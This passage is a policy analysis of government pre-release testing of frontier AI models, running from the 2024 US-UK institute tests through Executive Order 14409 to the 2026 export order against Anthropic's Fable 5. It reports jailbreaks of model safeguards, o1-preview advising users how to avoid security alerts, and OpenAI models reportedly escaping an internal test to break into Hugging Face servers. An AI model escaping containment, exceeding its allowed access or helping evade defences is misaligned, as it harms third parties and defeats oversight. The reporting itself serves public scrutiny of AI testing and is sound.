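The two institutes ran separate tests of the same model before its release. They used the same basic agent design, discussed methods and findings with each other, and published one report. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes the work as "separate but complementary tests". The trade publication MLex called the testing parallel and put "joint" in quotation marks in its headline, *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024).

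The American team mostly used public benchmarks, which other researchers can repeat, while the British team contributed private tasks that the models were unlikely to have seen. Together they tested more than either could have alone, but neither checked the other's main capability scores by repeating the same test. So when the cyber results for o1 diverged, nobody could tell how much of the difference came from the tasks and how much from the way each team had set up its agent.

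The institutes also drew on different experts. According to US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, US AISI had help testing o1 from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency on cyber, and from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security on biology. The cyber specialists read transcripts of the models at work and gave opinions on how realistic the challenges were and how the models might perform in real operations. The institutes published little of what these specialists concluded.

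The institutes also handled publication separately. UK AISI tested biological capabilities in both exercises but was "not publishing its findings in this domain at this time", and gave no reason. Withholding them is easy to defend, since a detailed account of how a model helps with dangerous biology could itself be dangerous. But the public results therefore leave out half of the work in one of the areas that worries governments most. Readers who see mostly reassuring multiple-choice scores can't tell whether the British findings were equally reassuring.

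Each institute had its own arrangements with the companies, so one could have lost access while the other kept it. A joint test is therefore best recorded in a scenario as two governments' access to one model.

### The access behind the results

The institutes had access to each model for "a limited period", but did not publish how long. They expected ordinary users, with more time, to find ways to get better performance out of Sonnet and bypass its safeguards more thoroughly. UK AISI said it did not have time to assess the upper limit of o1's cyber capabilities. Its staff had found that o1-preview could warn users when a hacking technique might trigger a security alert and advise them on how to avoid it. They inferred that o1 could probably do the same because it was stronger at related tasks.

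The testers also had versions that could differ from the released products, a minor caveat for Sonnet but a serious one for o1. The early version of o1 lacked some of the protections planned for release, and it had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. Staff adjusted their prompts and added simple ways for the agent to recover from errors. Problems remained after the first full run, so they made more repairs using the practice tasks and ran the whole set again. They warned that a version better suited to using tools might score higher on many of the tests, and made no claims about any other version.

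One British result suggests how much this could matter. On tasks where the model had to notice that some of its tools were deliberately faulty, o1 succeeded 24% of the time, compared with 73% for its predecessor, o1-preview. The new model is unlikely to have been that much worse at noticing errors. The tested version's trouble with tools is a more plausible explanation, and if it is the right one, the score is weak evidence about the o1 that customers received. Testing an early version gives officials more warning, but the company may still be repairing the model they test.

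The reports only partly describe how much access the testers had. Almost all the testing they describe required only sending prompts and reading the replies. The one exception, described in an appendix, is that US AISI graded some answers with a "helpful-only" version of the upgraded Sonnet that Anthropic had not released, because a normal model might have refused to read the most harmful ones. It is not public whether US AISI also ran its capability tests on that version, or whether OpenAI provided an equivalent.

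Outsiders learned the results four weeks after Sonnet went on sale and 13 days after o1 did. The companies' own launch documents mentioned the tests but left out the results. Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum* gives the company's own judgement that the model did not need the stricter level of safeguards in Anthropic's safety policy. OpenAI (2024) wrote in its system card for o1 that the two institutes had tested "a version of the o1 model", with the results "not included in this report". The institutes had shared their initial findings with both companies before release, but neither joint report describes any change that a company made as a result.

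In both reports, the institutes also warned readers not to take the results as indicating whether a model was "safe or appropriate for release". They had measured a few abilities at one moment, with methods still developing, and a model's danger also depends on many other things, including who uses it and what defences they face. A model could score poorly on all these tests and still be dangerous in a way nobody had tested.

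The tests could show roughly whether a new model was much more capable than those already available. This is useful before a launch, because a model no better than its rivals gives criminals little that they don't already have. The institutes found o1 largely on par with the comparison models outside cryptography. But the baseline changes as new models are released. The upgraded Sonnet, which was the new model in November, was part of the baseline in December. If each model is only slightly better than the last, every test can show little change even as the models become far more dangerous over two years. To notice that, a government would also need to compare each new model with a fixed level of ability, such as the skill required to break into a power company's network.

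## The 2026 US agreements and Executive Order 14409

On 5 May 2026 the American centre, CAISI, announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed memoranda in 2024, so CAISI now had arrangements with five developers. Four weeks later President Trump signed an executive order that created a second route for government testing. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic intelligence agency, decides which models that route covers.

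### The agreements with CAISI

According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements let CAISI evaluate models before they are publicly available, assess them after release and do other research with the developers. The 2024 memoranda allowed much the same work. The clearest change is in the depth of access. NIST's 2024 announcement did not describe what testers could do with a model, but in 2026 NIST wrote that developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. The British institute's staff had wanted such models after their first year of testing. Because "frequently" describes only a common practice, a company could presumably decline.

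The agreements also support testing in classified environments, where staff can use secret knowledge of how real attackers work. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reported that the models "will be tested" in such environments, a stronger claim than NIST's wording. Evaluators from across government may take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts from several agencies. Specialists from the NSA and other agencies had already helped test o1 in 2024, so this part of the agreements mostly makes an existing practice routine.

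By May CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations. NIST's description includes tests after release and other research, so the figure isn't a count of pre-release tests. Some of the evaluations were of leading models that developers had still not released. Those models may have been due for launch later, but they could also include systems that a company was keeping for its own use.

CAISI also renegotiated its two older agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, to match the Commerce Secretary's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson told Axios that the partnerships were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs" (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*). NIST published neither the old texts nor the new ones, and its 2026 announcement omits the same details as the one from 2024, including the notice period and the terms for leaving. The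 newer announcement mentions "voluntary product improvements" as a benefit of testing, which suggests that companies still decide what to do about a bad result.

CAISI also lacked stable leadership while it took on this work. Its director, Chris Fall, had just arrived. His predecessor, former Anthropic employee Collin Burns, had reportedly been pushed out after four days.

### Mythos and the cancelled signing

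In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, one of the two models that later exceeded the British institute's trend for cyber abilities. Concern about Mythos "appear[s] to have accelerated" White House discussions of formal federal review, according to JBizNews' *Tech Giants Open AI Models to Government Vetting Before Public Launch*. The timing is consistent with that, since officials had briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on early plans by early May. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that some officials wanted the government to have first access to new models but no power to block their release. The White House's cyber office was working on a separate plan, under which the Pentagon would test models before federal, state and local governments used them.

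Early access is especially useful when a model is good at hacking, because defenders can use the model to find and fix flaws before criminals get it.

Some people in Washington wanted to go further, including Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, who suggested vetting AI models "just like an FDA drug". The FDA must approve medicines before they are sold. The draft order that reached the president in May was much milder. According to a copy obtained by Gizmodo, it would have let companies voluntarily give the government access to a model up to 90 days before its wider release. Trump called off the signing on the day it was scheduled, over concerns that the order could slow American companies in their competition with China, according to *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026). He signed a revised version on 2 June.

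The May draft already contained the sentence ruling out any licensing requirement. Frazier's account of the draft in Lawfare quotes it almost word for word, and Gizmodo also found that the draft stressed its voluntary nature. The administration had therefore decided against a mandate before the signing fell through. Olaizola Rosenblat mistakenly describes the sentence as one of two changes between the versions, the other being a cut from 90 days to 30.

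### The order, clause by clause

Executive Order 14409 is mostly about defending computer networks. Section 2 of the order (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026) directs agencies to protect their own systems and to set up a clearinghouse where the government and industry coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. The White House launched the clearinghouse in July as GOLD EAGLE. Officials must also help organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including the most capable AI models "where appropriate".

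Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, 60 days to set up the process for access to new models. It lists NIST, the parent of CAISI, only among the bodies to consult.

Under Section 3(a), the agencies must develop a classified test of how advanced a model's cyber abilities are. They must also set a threshold, and a model that reaches it counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model qualifies after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. The agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

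A threshold of this kind could provide a fixed level of ability against which to compare each new model, which the joint tests of 2024 lacked. It also measures the danger more directly than the compute thresholds in European and state law. But because the test is secret, nobody outside the process can work out in advance whether a model will pass it, whereas a developer can estimate a model's training compute before training begins. The order also covers only cyber abilities. If a model was mediocre at hacking but excellent at explaining how to make a pathogen, it would fall outside the definition, and the government would depend on the CAISI agreements to examine it.

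**Section 3(b)(i)** requires the agencies to design a voluntary framework "with AI developers" through which a developer can ask the government whether a model "under development" meets the definition of a covered model. To answer properly, the NSA would need either access to the model or test results it trusts. The order sets no timetable for this step, and it is unclear whether the time counts towards the 30 days in the next clause.

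Under Section 3(b)(ii), developers can give the government access to covered models for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". The clause sets no minimum. The order doesn't define these partners, though the word "other" implies that the government is one of them. It also doesn't specify whether testers get a version without safeguards or what happens if they find something alarming.

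The same clause makes access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure, which protect the company. A developer would worry about a spy or careless official leaking a model worth billions of dollars. It would also worry about what the agency itself might do with the model, since the NSA breaks into foreign networks as well as defending American ones. Limits on use could rule out using the model for such break-ins. But nondisclosure terms could also stop officials from warning a power company about what they had found. The order leaves this balance to whoever writes the detailed terms.

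Section 3(b)(iii) lets developers "collaborate" with the government to select the trusted partners that get early access, with the aim of promoting secure innovation and strengthening critical infrastructure. It sets no selection criteria, no limit on the number of partners and no application procedure. Under Section 5, the order creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a bank that officials turned down could not sue under the order.

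**Section 3(c)** is a disclaimer that nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing a model. It only stops officials from using section 3 as the basis for a licence. Section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, and ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used its export powers against two Anthropic models.

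### Which release the 30 days count from

The order gives the government 30 days with a model before the developer plans to release it to trusted partners, as Heath pointed out in Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*. Many press reports wrongly described the 30 days as ending at public release, which may come much later.

Suppose a company's staff start using a new model on 1 July. The NSA designates it as covered in August. The company plans to give the model to a group of banks and electricity firms on 1 October and to put it on sale on 15 November. It offers the government the full 30 days.

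| Date | Who gets the model | Days until public release |
|---|---|---|
| 1 July | The company's own staff | 137 |
| 1 September | Government testers | 75 |
| 1 October | Trusted partners | 45 |
| 15 November | The public | 0 |

The government has the model for 30 days before the partners get it. If its access continues during the partner stage, which the order doesn't settle, it has the model for 75 days before the public does. If the 30 days were counted back from the public launch instead, testers would get the model only on 16 October, more than two weeks after the banks.

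The cut from 90 days to 30 also makes less difference to the government's start date when a company releases its model to partners first. According to Gizmodo, the May draft counted its 90 days back from a model's wider release. In this example they would have begun on 17 August, only 15 days earlier than under the signed order. With a partner stage of 60 days, the start dates would be the same. The cut matters most when a company skips the partner stage and sells its model to everyone at once.

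None of these dates reflects use inside the company. By 1 September, the company's staff have had the model for two months. The order does not entitle officials to see the model earlier, although a developer may approach them while it is still in development.

Heath also noticed that the partner stage has no end date, so a developer and the government could agree to limit a model to the chosen partners indefinitely. Whether that is alarming depends on the model. A long partner stage might be the responsible choice for a model that can break into most hospitals' computer systems, but it would also leave a few companies with a valuable tool that their competitors could not buy.

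### The framework nobody outside can read

The 60 days ran out on 1 August. Two days later a White House official said the framework was "complete by the deadline", but the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August officials reviewed it with invited companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only companies in the process would get the details, leaving American allies and everyone else without them.

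Even those companies didn't get to keep a copy. They had sent back edits on a draft, but according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026), officials at the August meeting did not let them scan or photograph the final text, so they were essentially relying on memory. The same report found that the framework had no process for companies to tell the public about incidents that their models cause before release. The omission was conspicuous because in July, OpenAI's models had escaped from an internal test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

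People at the meetings described some of the framework's contents. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), it defines a covered model as a closed-source one, meaning that the developer keeps the weights to itself, with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state of the art". Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) also reported, in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, that open models, whose weights anyone can download, are exempt.

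The exemption does little harm as long as open models are well behind closed ones. If an open model caught up, it would most need testing before release. A company can withdraw a closed model or tighten its safeguards after launch, but it can't recall weights that thousands of people have copied.

On 7 August Protect Democracy, an American non-profit, asked four agencies for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, the law that lets anyone request federal records. It sued them on 1 September. Its *Complaint* (2026) asks for the framework's text, the terms of participation, the participants' identities and the criteria for granting access, but expressly leaves out the classified benchmarks and thresholds. The complaint quotes an official's remark to Axios in August to show that the rest could be public: "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast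 them".

Protect Democracy argued that the records would soon be useless, because companies release new models every few weeks and the government applies its rules again to each one. It also contrasted the government's secrecy with the openness that followed the Hugging Face break-in. Within about six weeks, OpenAI and the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research had published long accounts of what went wrong. But outside researchers working on that kind of failure could not find out whether the government's process included tests for it.

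In September the two sides agreed on a narrower request, but on 30 October the government withheld everything. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported the refusal. The fullest description comes from a blog, Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), which summarised the government's letter and its index of the withheld records. There were 30 records with 60 pages between them:

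- The framework itself is a seven-page document dated 31 July, with the title "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models".
- A seven-page draft executive order dated 24 May is the only record the government offered on its legal authority.
- The other 28 records, 46 pages in all, are mostly emails telling AI companies which trusted partners the government had cleared to use a covered model before release.

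The emails in the index run from 25 June to 17 September, so officials were clearing partners more than a month before the framework was finished. The government said it withheld the names because they came from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted. So the joint choice of partners seems to begin with a developer proposing its own customers, and officials then approve some or all of them. An organisation that isn't already a customer of a leading developer may never be considered.

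One of the government's grounds for withholding the framework is the national security exemption, which by law protects only properly classified information. But an official implied in August that the framework was unclassified. Either the official was wrong, or someone classified at least part of it later. In the documents it reviewed, Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's claims.

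The administration has been more open about a separate agreement. On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", a voluntary plan based on independent audits and internal controls, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, The Straits Times reported in *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). On 3 December the heads of the administration's AI task force and company leaders set deadlines for four goals of the accord, which Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, described as nonbinding. The companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December, and dates for control standards and board reviews follow in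 January, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

An audit by a firm the developer hires is not government access, even if the government asked for the audit. The accord's signatories also differ from the companies with CAISI agreements. Microsoft has a CAISI agreement but did not sign the accord, while Meta and Nvidia signed the accord but are not among the five developers with announced CAISI agreements.

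### The case for keeping it voluntary and secret

The administration argues that the United States leads in AI because the government has not burdened the industry with rules. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order as a way to strengthen cyber defence while keeping that lead. The practical argument for the voluntary approach is stronger. The order invokes no statute that would let officials demand models, and Heath, a critic of the order, thinks courts would have quickly stopped a permit system without such a statute. A law would have taken Congress months or years, whereas the agencies finished the framework in 60 days. British ministers had made the same argument about speed in 2023.

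Some of the secrecy is also easy to justify. If the NSA published its benchmark, a developer could train a model to score just under the threshold, and foreign hackers would learn which skills American officials fear most. Thieves would learn from a list of trusted partners where to look for a powerful hacking tool.

These reasons don't obviously apply to how a company submits a model, how long officials keep it and what they may do with it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations told Fortune (2026) that the decision to hide the framework was "baffling". In another Fortune article (2026), the non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable federal rules, objected that a rulebook meant to protect the public doesn't work if only tech companies know its contents. Opponents of regulation objected too. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think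 tank, told Semafor that the administration was creating a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

The same Semafor report includes the objection that companies that missed the briefing may stay out because they don't know what they would be joining. Smaller developers are the most likely to be in this position. The administration should find this objection the hardest to dismiss, because a voluntary process works only if companies join. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview, and that a coalition from both left and right wanted the text published.

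### Mandatory rules or fewer discretionary ones

Olaizola Rosenblat thinks the order has the right parts and only needs to be mandatory. The usual objection to mandatory testing is that nobody can measure a model's danger well enough to base a law on it. She accepts this for many harms. Unlike a medicine, which has a fixed formula, a model behaves differently after fine-tuning, with different users or when connected to other systems, and tests for help with bioweapons are still contested. But she argues that cybersecurity is relatively objective, because a model either exploits a real flaw or doesn't. The order already requires a benchmark and a threshold for this area, so the remaining obstacle is political. Without a mandate, developers that are reckless, controlled by a foreign adversary or tired of cooperating can stay out of the process.

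Her point about the unwilling developer is right, and the British experience in 2024 supports it. Her claim about measurement is too confident. Testers can establish whether a model broke into a particular system, but whether it exceeds a general threshold depends on which systems they choose, how many attempts they allow and what tools they provide. The American and British cyber results for o1 had already supported different conclusions. A company under a legal duty would have every reason to dispute the testers' choices. A statute could address this by fixing a test procedure and allowing appeals, but that would require disclosing more about the benchmark than the NSA might want.

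Heath is less worried about companies refusing than about why they agree. On his account, the order offers leading developers a partnership in which they help write the rules, help choose who gets early access and gain status as government-approved suppliers. Officials gain control over who can use the best models. Both can exercise these powers without a statute or a public rule-making process, and with little prospect of court review. Smaller companies then have to seek good relations with the agencies. Heath noted that, within a day of the signing, a law firm was advising clients to position themselves for "trusted-partner designation".

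Heath therefore opposes compulsion, which Olaizola Rosenblat favours, and argues that a mandatory process would only entrench the same insiders. They disagree mainly because they imagine different mandates. A law that only required companies to enter the existing process would indeed strengthen officials who answer to nobody. But one with published criteria, time limits and a right of appeal would remove much of the discretion Heath objects to, and would also bind the developer that Olaizola Rosenblat worries about.

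Heath wrote soon after the signing and allowed that the order might come to nothing. The index of withheld records suggests that he was right about how partners would be chosen, since officials have been approving names from companies' customer lists without public criteria. The index doesn't show favouritism, because officials may have approved every hospital and bank that a developer proposed, and the secrecy makes it impossible to tell.

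In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan (Iris) Liu proposes a more modest remedy. She objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody with the relevant expertise can catch a mistake. She proposes using federally funded research centres as outside assessors, with the agencies keeping the final decision. These centres are non-profit bodies, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, that do technical work for the government under long-term contracts. NIST would also publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does.

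The research centres have secure buildings and suitable staff, and unlike an auditor that a developer hires, they don't depend on money from AI developers. They are less independent of the government, because the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA, would designate them. They would therefore be better placed to catch a technical error than to resist a political decision about which companies to favour.

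Liu admits that an extra assessor takes time and resources but considers this manageable. A review before the designation could delay a launch without using up the government's 30 days. A ten-day review during those 30 days would use a third of the maximum the order allows. British testers need several weeks for their deepest round of tests, so they could fit one into the remaining 20 days only if everything went smoothly. Having the assessor check the benchmark once or twice a year, instead of every model, would avoid most of the delay but miss mistakes in how the NSA applied the benchmark to a particular model.

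## The June 2026 export order against Anthropic and the limited launch of GPT-5.6

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026, a week after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. By Friday night it had switched both models off for everyone outside the company. The Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to get a licence before letting foreign nationals use them, and Anthropic had no quick way to tell which users were foreign. Two weeks later OpenAI restricted the launch of its new model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request.

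| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | On general sale | Open to selected cyber defenders | Unreleased |
| 12 June | Off worldwide | Off worldwide | Unreleased |
| 26 June | Still off | Back for approved US organisations | Open to selected partners |
| 1 July | Back worldwide | Access still expanding | Open to selected partners |
| 8 July | On general sale | Access still expanding | Reportedly cleared for broad launch |

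### What testers saw before the release

Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Mythos 5 came without the usual cyber safeguards and was available only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend important software. Fable 5 went on general sale with classifiers, separate AI systems that detect requests about hacking, biology, chemistry or copying the model. When a classifier flagged a request, an older, weaker model answered instead. Fable's danger therefore depended on how well the classifiers worked, because a user who got past them would be closer to using Mythos.

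Jailbreaking means getting past a model's safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one kind of answer, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful tasks. Anthropic expected narrow jailbreaks, so it set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. A user who got slightly past the classifiers would then usually reach only harmless material.

American officials had access to Fable before its release. In the weeks before launch, the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking the model's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None of them found a universal jailbreak, though UK AISI made progress towards one in a brief initial session. Anthropic did not publish how many of those hours the US government contributed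 or which US agency's staff took part.

*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had told the government several times that it planned to release Fable on 9 June, and that the government did not object. In *They screwed us* (Axios, 2026), Anthropic claimed to have received explicit approval, while officials complained that it had failed to "honor" the new executive order. Sources told Fox Business that the government had described the release as the order's first test case (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). But the agencies did not finish the order's voluntary framework until 31 July, so Anthropic had no settled procedure to follow in June.

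### From Amazon's warning to the shutdown

On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned senior officials that his researchers had got round Fable's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so it had little obvious reason to harm the company. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026), in Politico, cited a person familiar with the company's discussions who said the administration had asked for Amazon's feedback. At least five other companies contacted officials.

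Senior officials met on Friday morning. A White House official told Politico that officials had consulted the National Security Agency about Amazon's findings and felt they had "proof". Anthropic says the government called at 1 p.m., cited a national security threat without describing it, and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had three calls with officials that day and argued that the jailbreak was too narrow to be dangerous. The Commerce Secretary's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

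The two sides disagree about whether Anthropic refused to cooperate. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to the president, wrote that officials had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model and that he had refused. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix anything and that the first call contained no details, only the demand to pull Fable. The 90-minute deadline passed at 2:30 p.m., and Fable was still available when the letter came almost three hours later, so Anthropic had declined to withdraw it on demand. That doesn't establish that the company refused to repair it, and the public evidence doesn't show whether officials ever offered it enough time and information to do so.

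They also disagree about how dangerous the jailbreak was. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon's researchers got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, many weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the code, including Haiku 4.5, a much less capable Claude model. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic showed Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked questions normal defenders would ask. Officials described something much worse. According to Fox Business's report of their account, the jailbreak gave access to the full cyber abilities of Mythos.

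Anthropic had an interest in making the jailbreak look trivial, but its account is specific enough for others to check by repeating the tasks. The administration did not publish comparable evidence. Anthropic also reported that CAISI researchers had tested both the original and the repaired safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the government's testers had a higher opinion of the original safeguards than the officials behind the export order did.

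The order may have had another motive. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said the administration suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. A few weeks earlier, officials had threatened Anthropic with export controls after Mythos reached a foreign company that they believed had ties to the Chinese Communist Party. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic had cut off the company, a global telecoms firm, without needing the threat. Anthropic said officials never mentioned Chinese access in the calls about Fable.

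### Whether the government's own tests mattered

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. When members pressed him on whether his bureau had done the analysis, he said assessment was CAISI's job (S&P Global, 2026).

Outsiders cannot check this against a CAISI report because, days after the executive order, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its model evaluations, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. Tests before the release are unlikely to have led to the order because, by Anthropic's account, the government had weeks of access and raised no objection, then acted within about a day of hearing from Amazon. Earlier testing may have helped the NSA judge Amazon's report so quickly, but there is no public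 evidence of that.

The government's testers may have missed this jailbreak, or found similar ones and considered them harmless. Either is plausible, since Anthropic had warned at launch that nobody could rule out jailbreaks. Users also have far more time than testers to find ways around a model's safeguards, as the two institutes had expected with Sonnet in 2024.

### How an export rule reached a chatbot

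The Commerce Department controls exports of civilian technology that could have military or intelligence uses, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and its regulations. If an engineer in California gives controlled technology to a Chinese colleague in the same office, the regulations treat this as an export to China, known as a "deemed export". The colleague counts as foreign unless they are an American citizen or a lawful permanent resident.

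The Commerce Department normally controls a technology by adding it to a public list. It can act faster by sending an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export, with immediate effect and no public consultation. Officials have used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The letter to Anthropic covered every foreign national in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company disobeyed but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

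Lutnick relied on two legal provisions, which the law firm Mayer Brown examined in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets the Commerce Department require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The second provision fits the suspicions about Chinese access better than a jailbreak. It also doesn't obviously explain why a civilian in Canada should need a licence to use Fable.

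A more basic objection is that using a model remotely may not be an export at all. The user types a prompt and gets an answer, while the weights and source code stay on the developer's servers. In opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department's export bureau said that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also cites a 2016 rule, under which potential access to a technology does not by itself count as releasing it. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to remote use, which would have had little purpose if the department already had that power.

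The government could reply in two ways. First, it could point to distillation, in which a rival asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. If distillation copies the technology, then access to the model leaks it. But the same regulations don't treat sharing a program's machine-readable code with a foreigner as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can work backwards from that code to the source code.

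*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out the other reply, which is that some of the model's answers might be exports. The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item, and some hacking tools are controlled, so an answer explaining how to use one might qualify. But most of what people ask Fable has nothing to do with hacking, and Lutnick's letter restricted the whole model. To justify that, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably block the dangerous answers, which the two sides disputed.

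The order had a stronger legal basis for any foreign employees with direct access to the weights, because the weights are clearly technology. Applying it to those employees also posed the greatest risk to the order's purpose, because some of them might have been needed to fix the jailbreak.

Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, considered the legal authority for the order plausible. The *Harvard Law Review* essay, which had the letter's text, called that authority "novel and uncertain". On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. The department withdrew the order a week later, which gave Legion most of what it wanted and left little urgency for a court to decide whether the department had the authority to issue it.

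### What Anthropic agreed to

Lutnick first relaxed the order on 26 June, when he allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) put the list at more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Lutnick reserved the right to change it "at any time" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). His letter also recorded Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models, but gave no details. He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

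In between, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The department had not published a standard for the repair to meet, and nobody outside the talks knows whether officials demanded this particular change or accepted it. Five senators later wrote a letter, published by Sen. Gillibrand's office (2026), asking what legal authority allowed the administration to request changes to a model while an export penalty was in prospect.

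When the controls ended, Anthropic announced four commitments about its future work with the government:

- For models that "materially advance" the frontier in areas relevant to national security, it will give government testers expanded early access to the model and its safeguards, so that they can test both before broad release. Anthropic's technical staff will work alongside them.
- It will quickly investigate significant jailbreaks and notify officials, and let them test the new safeguards it builds in response. Officials will also see its reports on misuse before publication.
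- It will set up teams to work on the government's priorities and provide computing power for government testing and research.
- It will help write a shared, voluntary security and testing standard for frontier developers.

The promise to share safeguards early is the most relevant to the dispute over Fable, which was about the model's safeguards rather than its underlying abilities. Having the company's engineers present, as the British testers had wanted, should help too. The free computing power is useful to a centre as small as CAISI, but it also makes the testers more dependent on the company they are testing.

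The commitments omit much of what the American agreements of 2024 and 2026 also omitted. Anthropic did not promise to allow a minimum testing period or to delay a launch if the testers found a problem. It did not say who decides whether a model materially advances the frontier. Its promise of access before "broad release" would also let it give a model to selected partners first. The private talks may have produced firmer terms, especially on "releases", but the public commitments do not give the government a veto.

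### OpenAI's limited launch

OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned. Instead, it gave the model only to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. OpenAI said it had previewed the model's capabilities to officials, who then asked for the limited launch. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, began his announcement of the change with "Bad news". *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article by Adam Conner, vice president for technology policy at the Center for American Progress, includes both statements.

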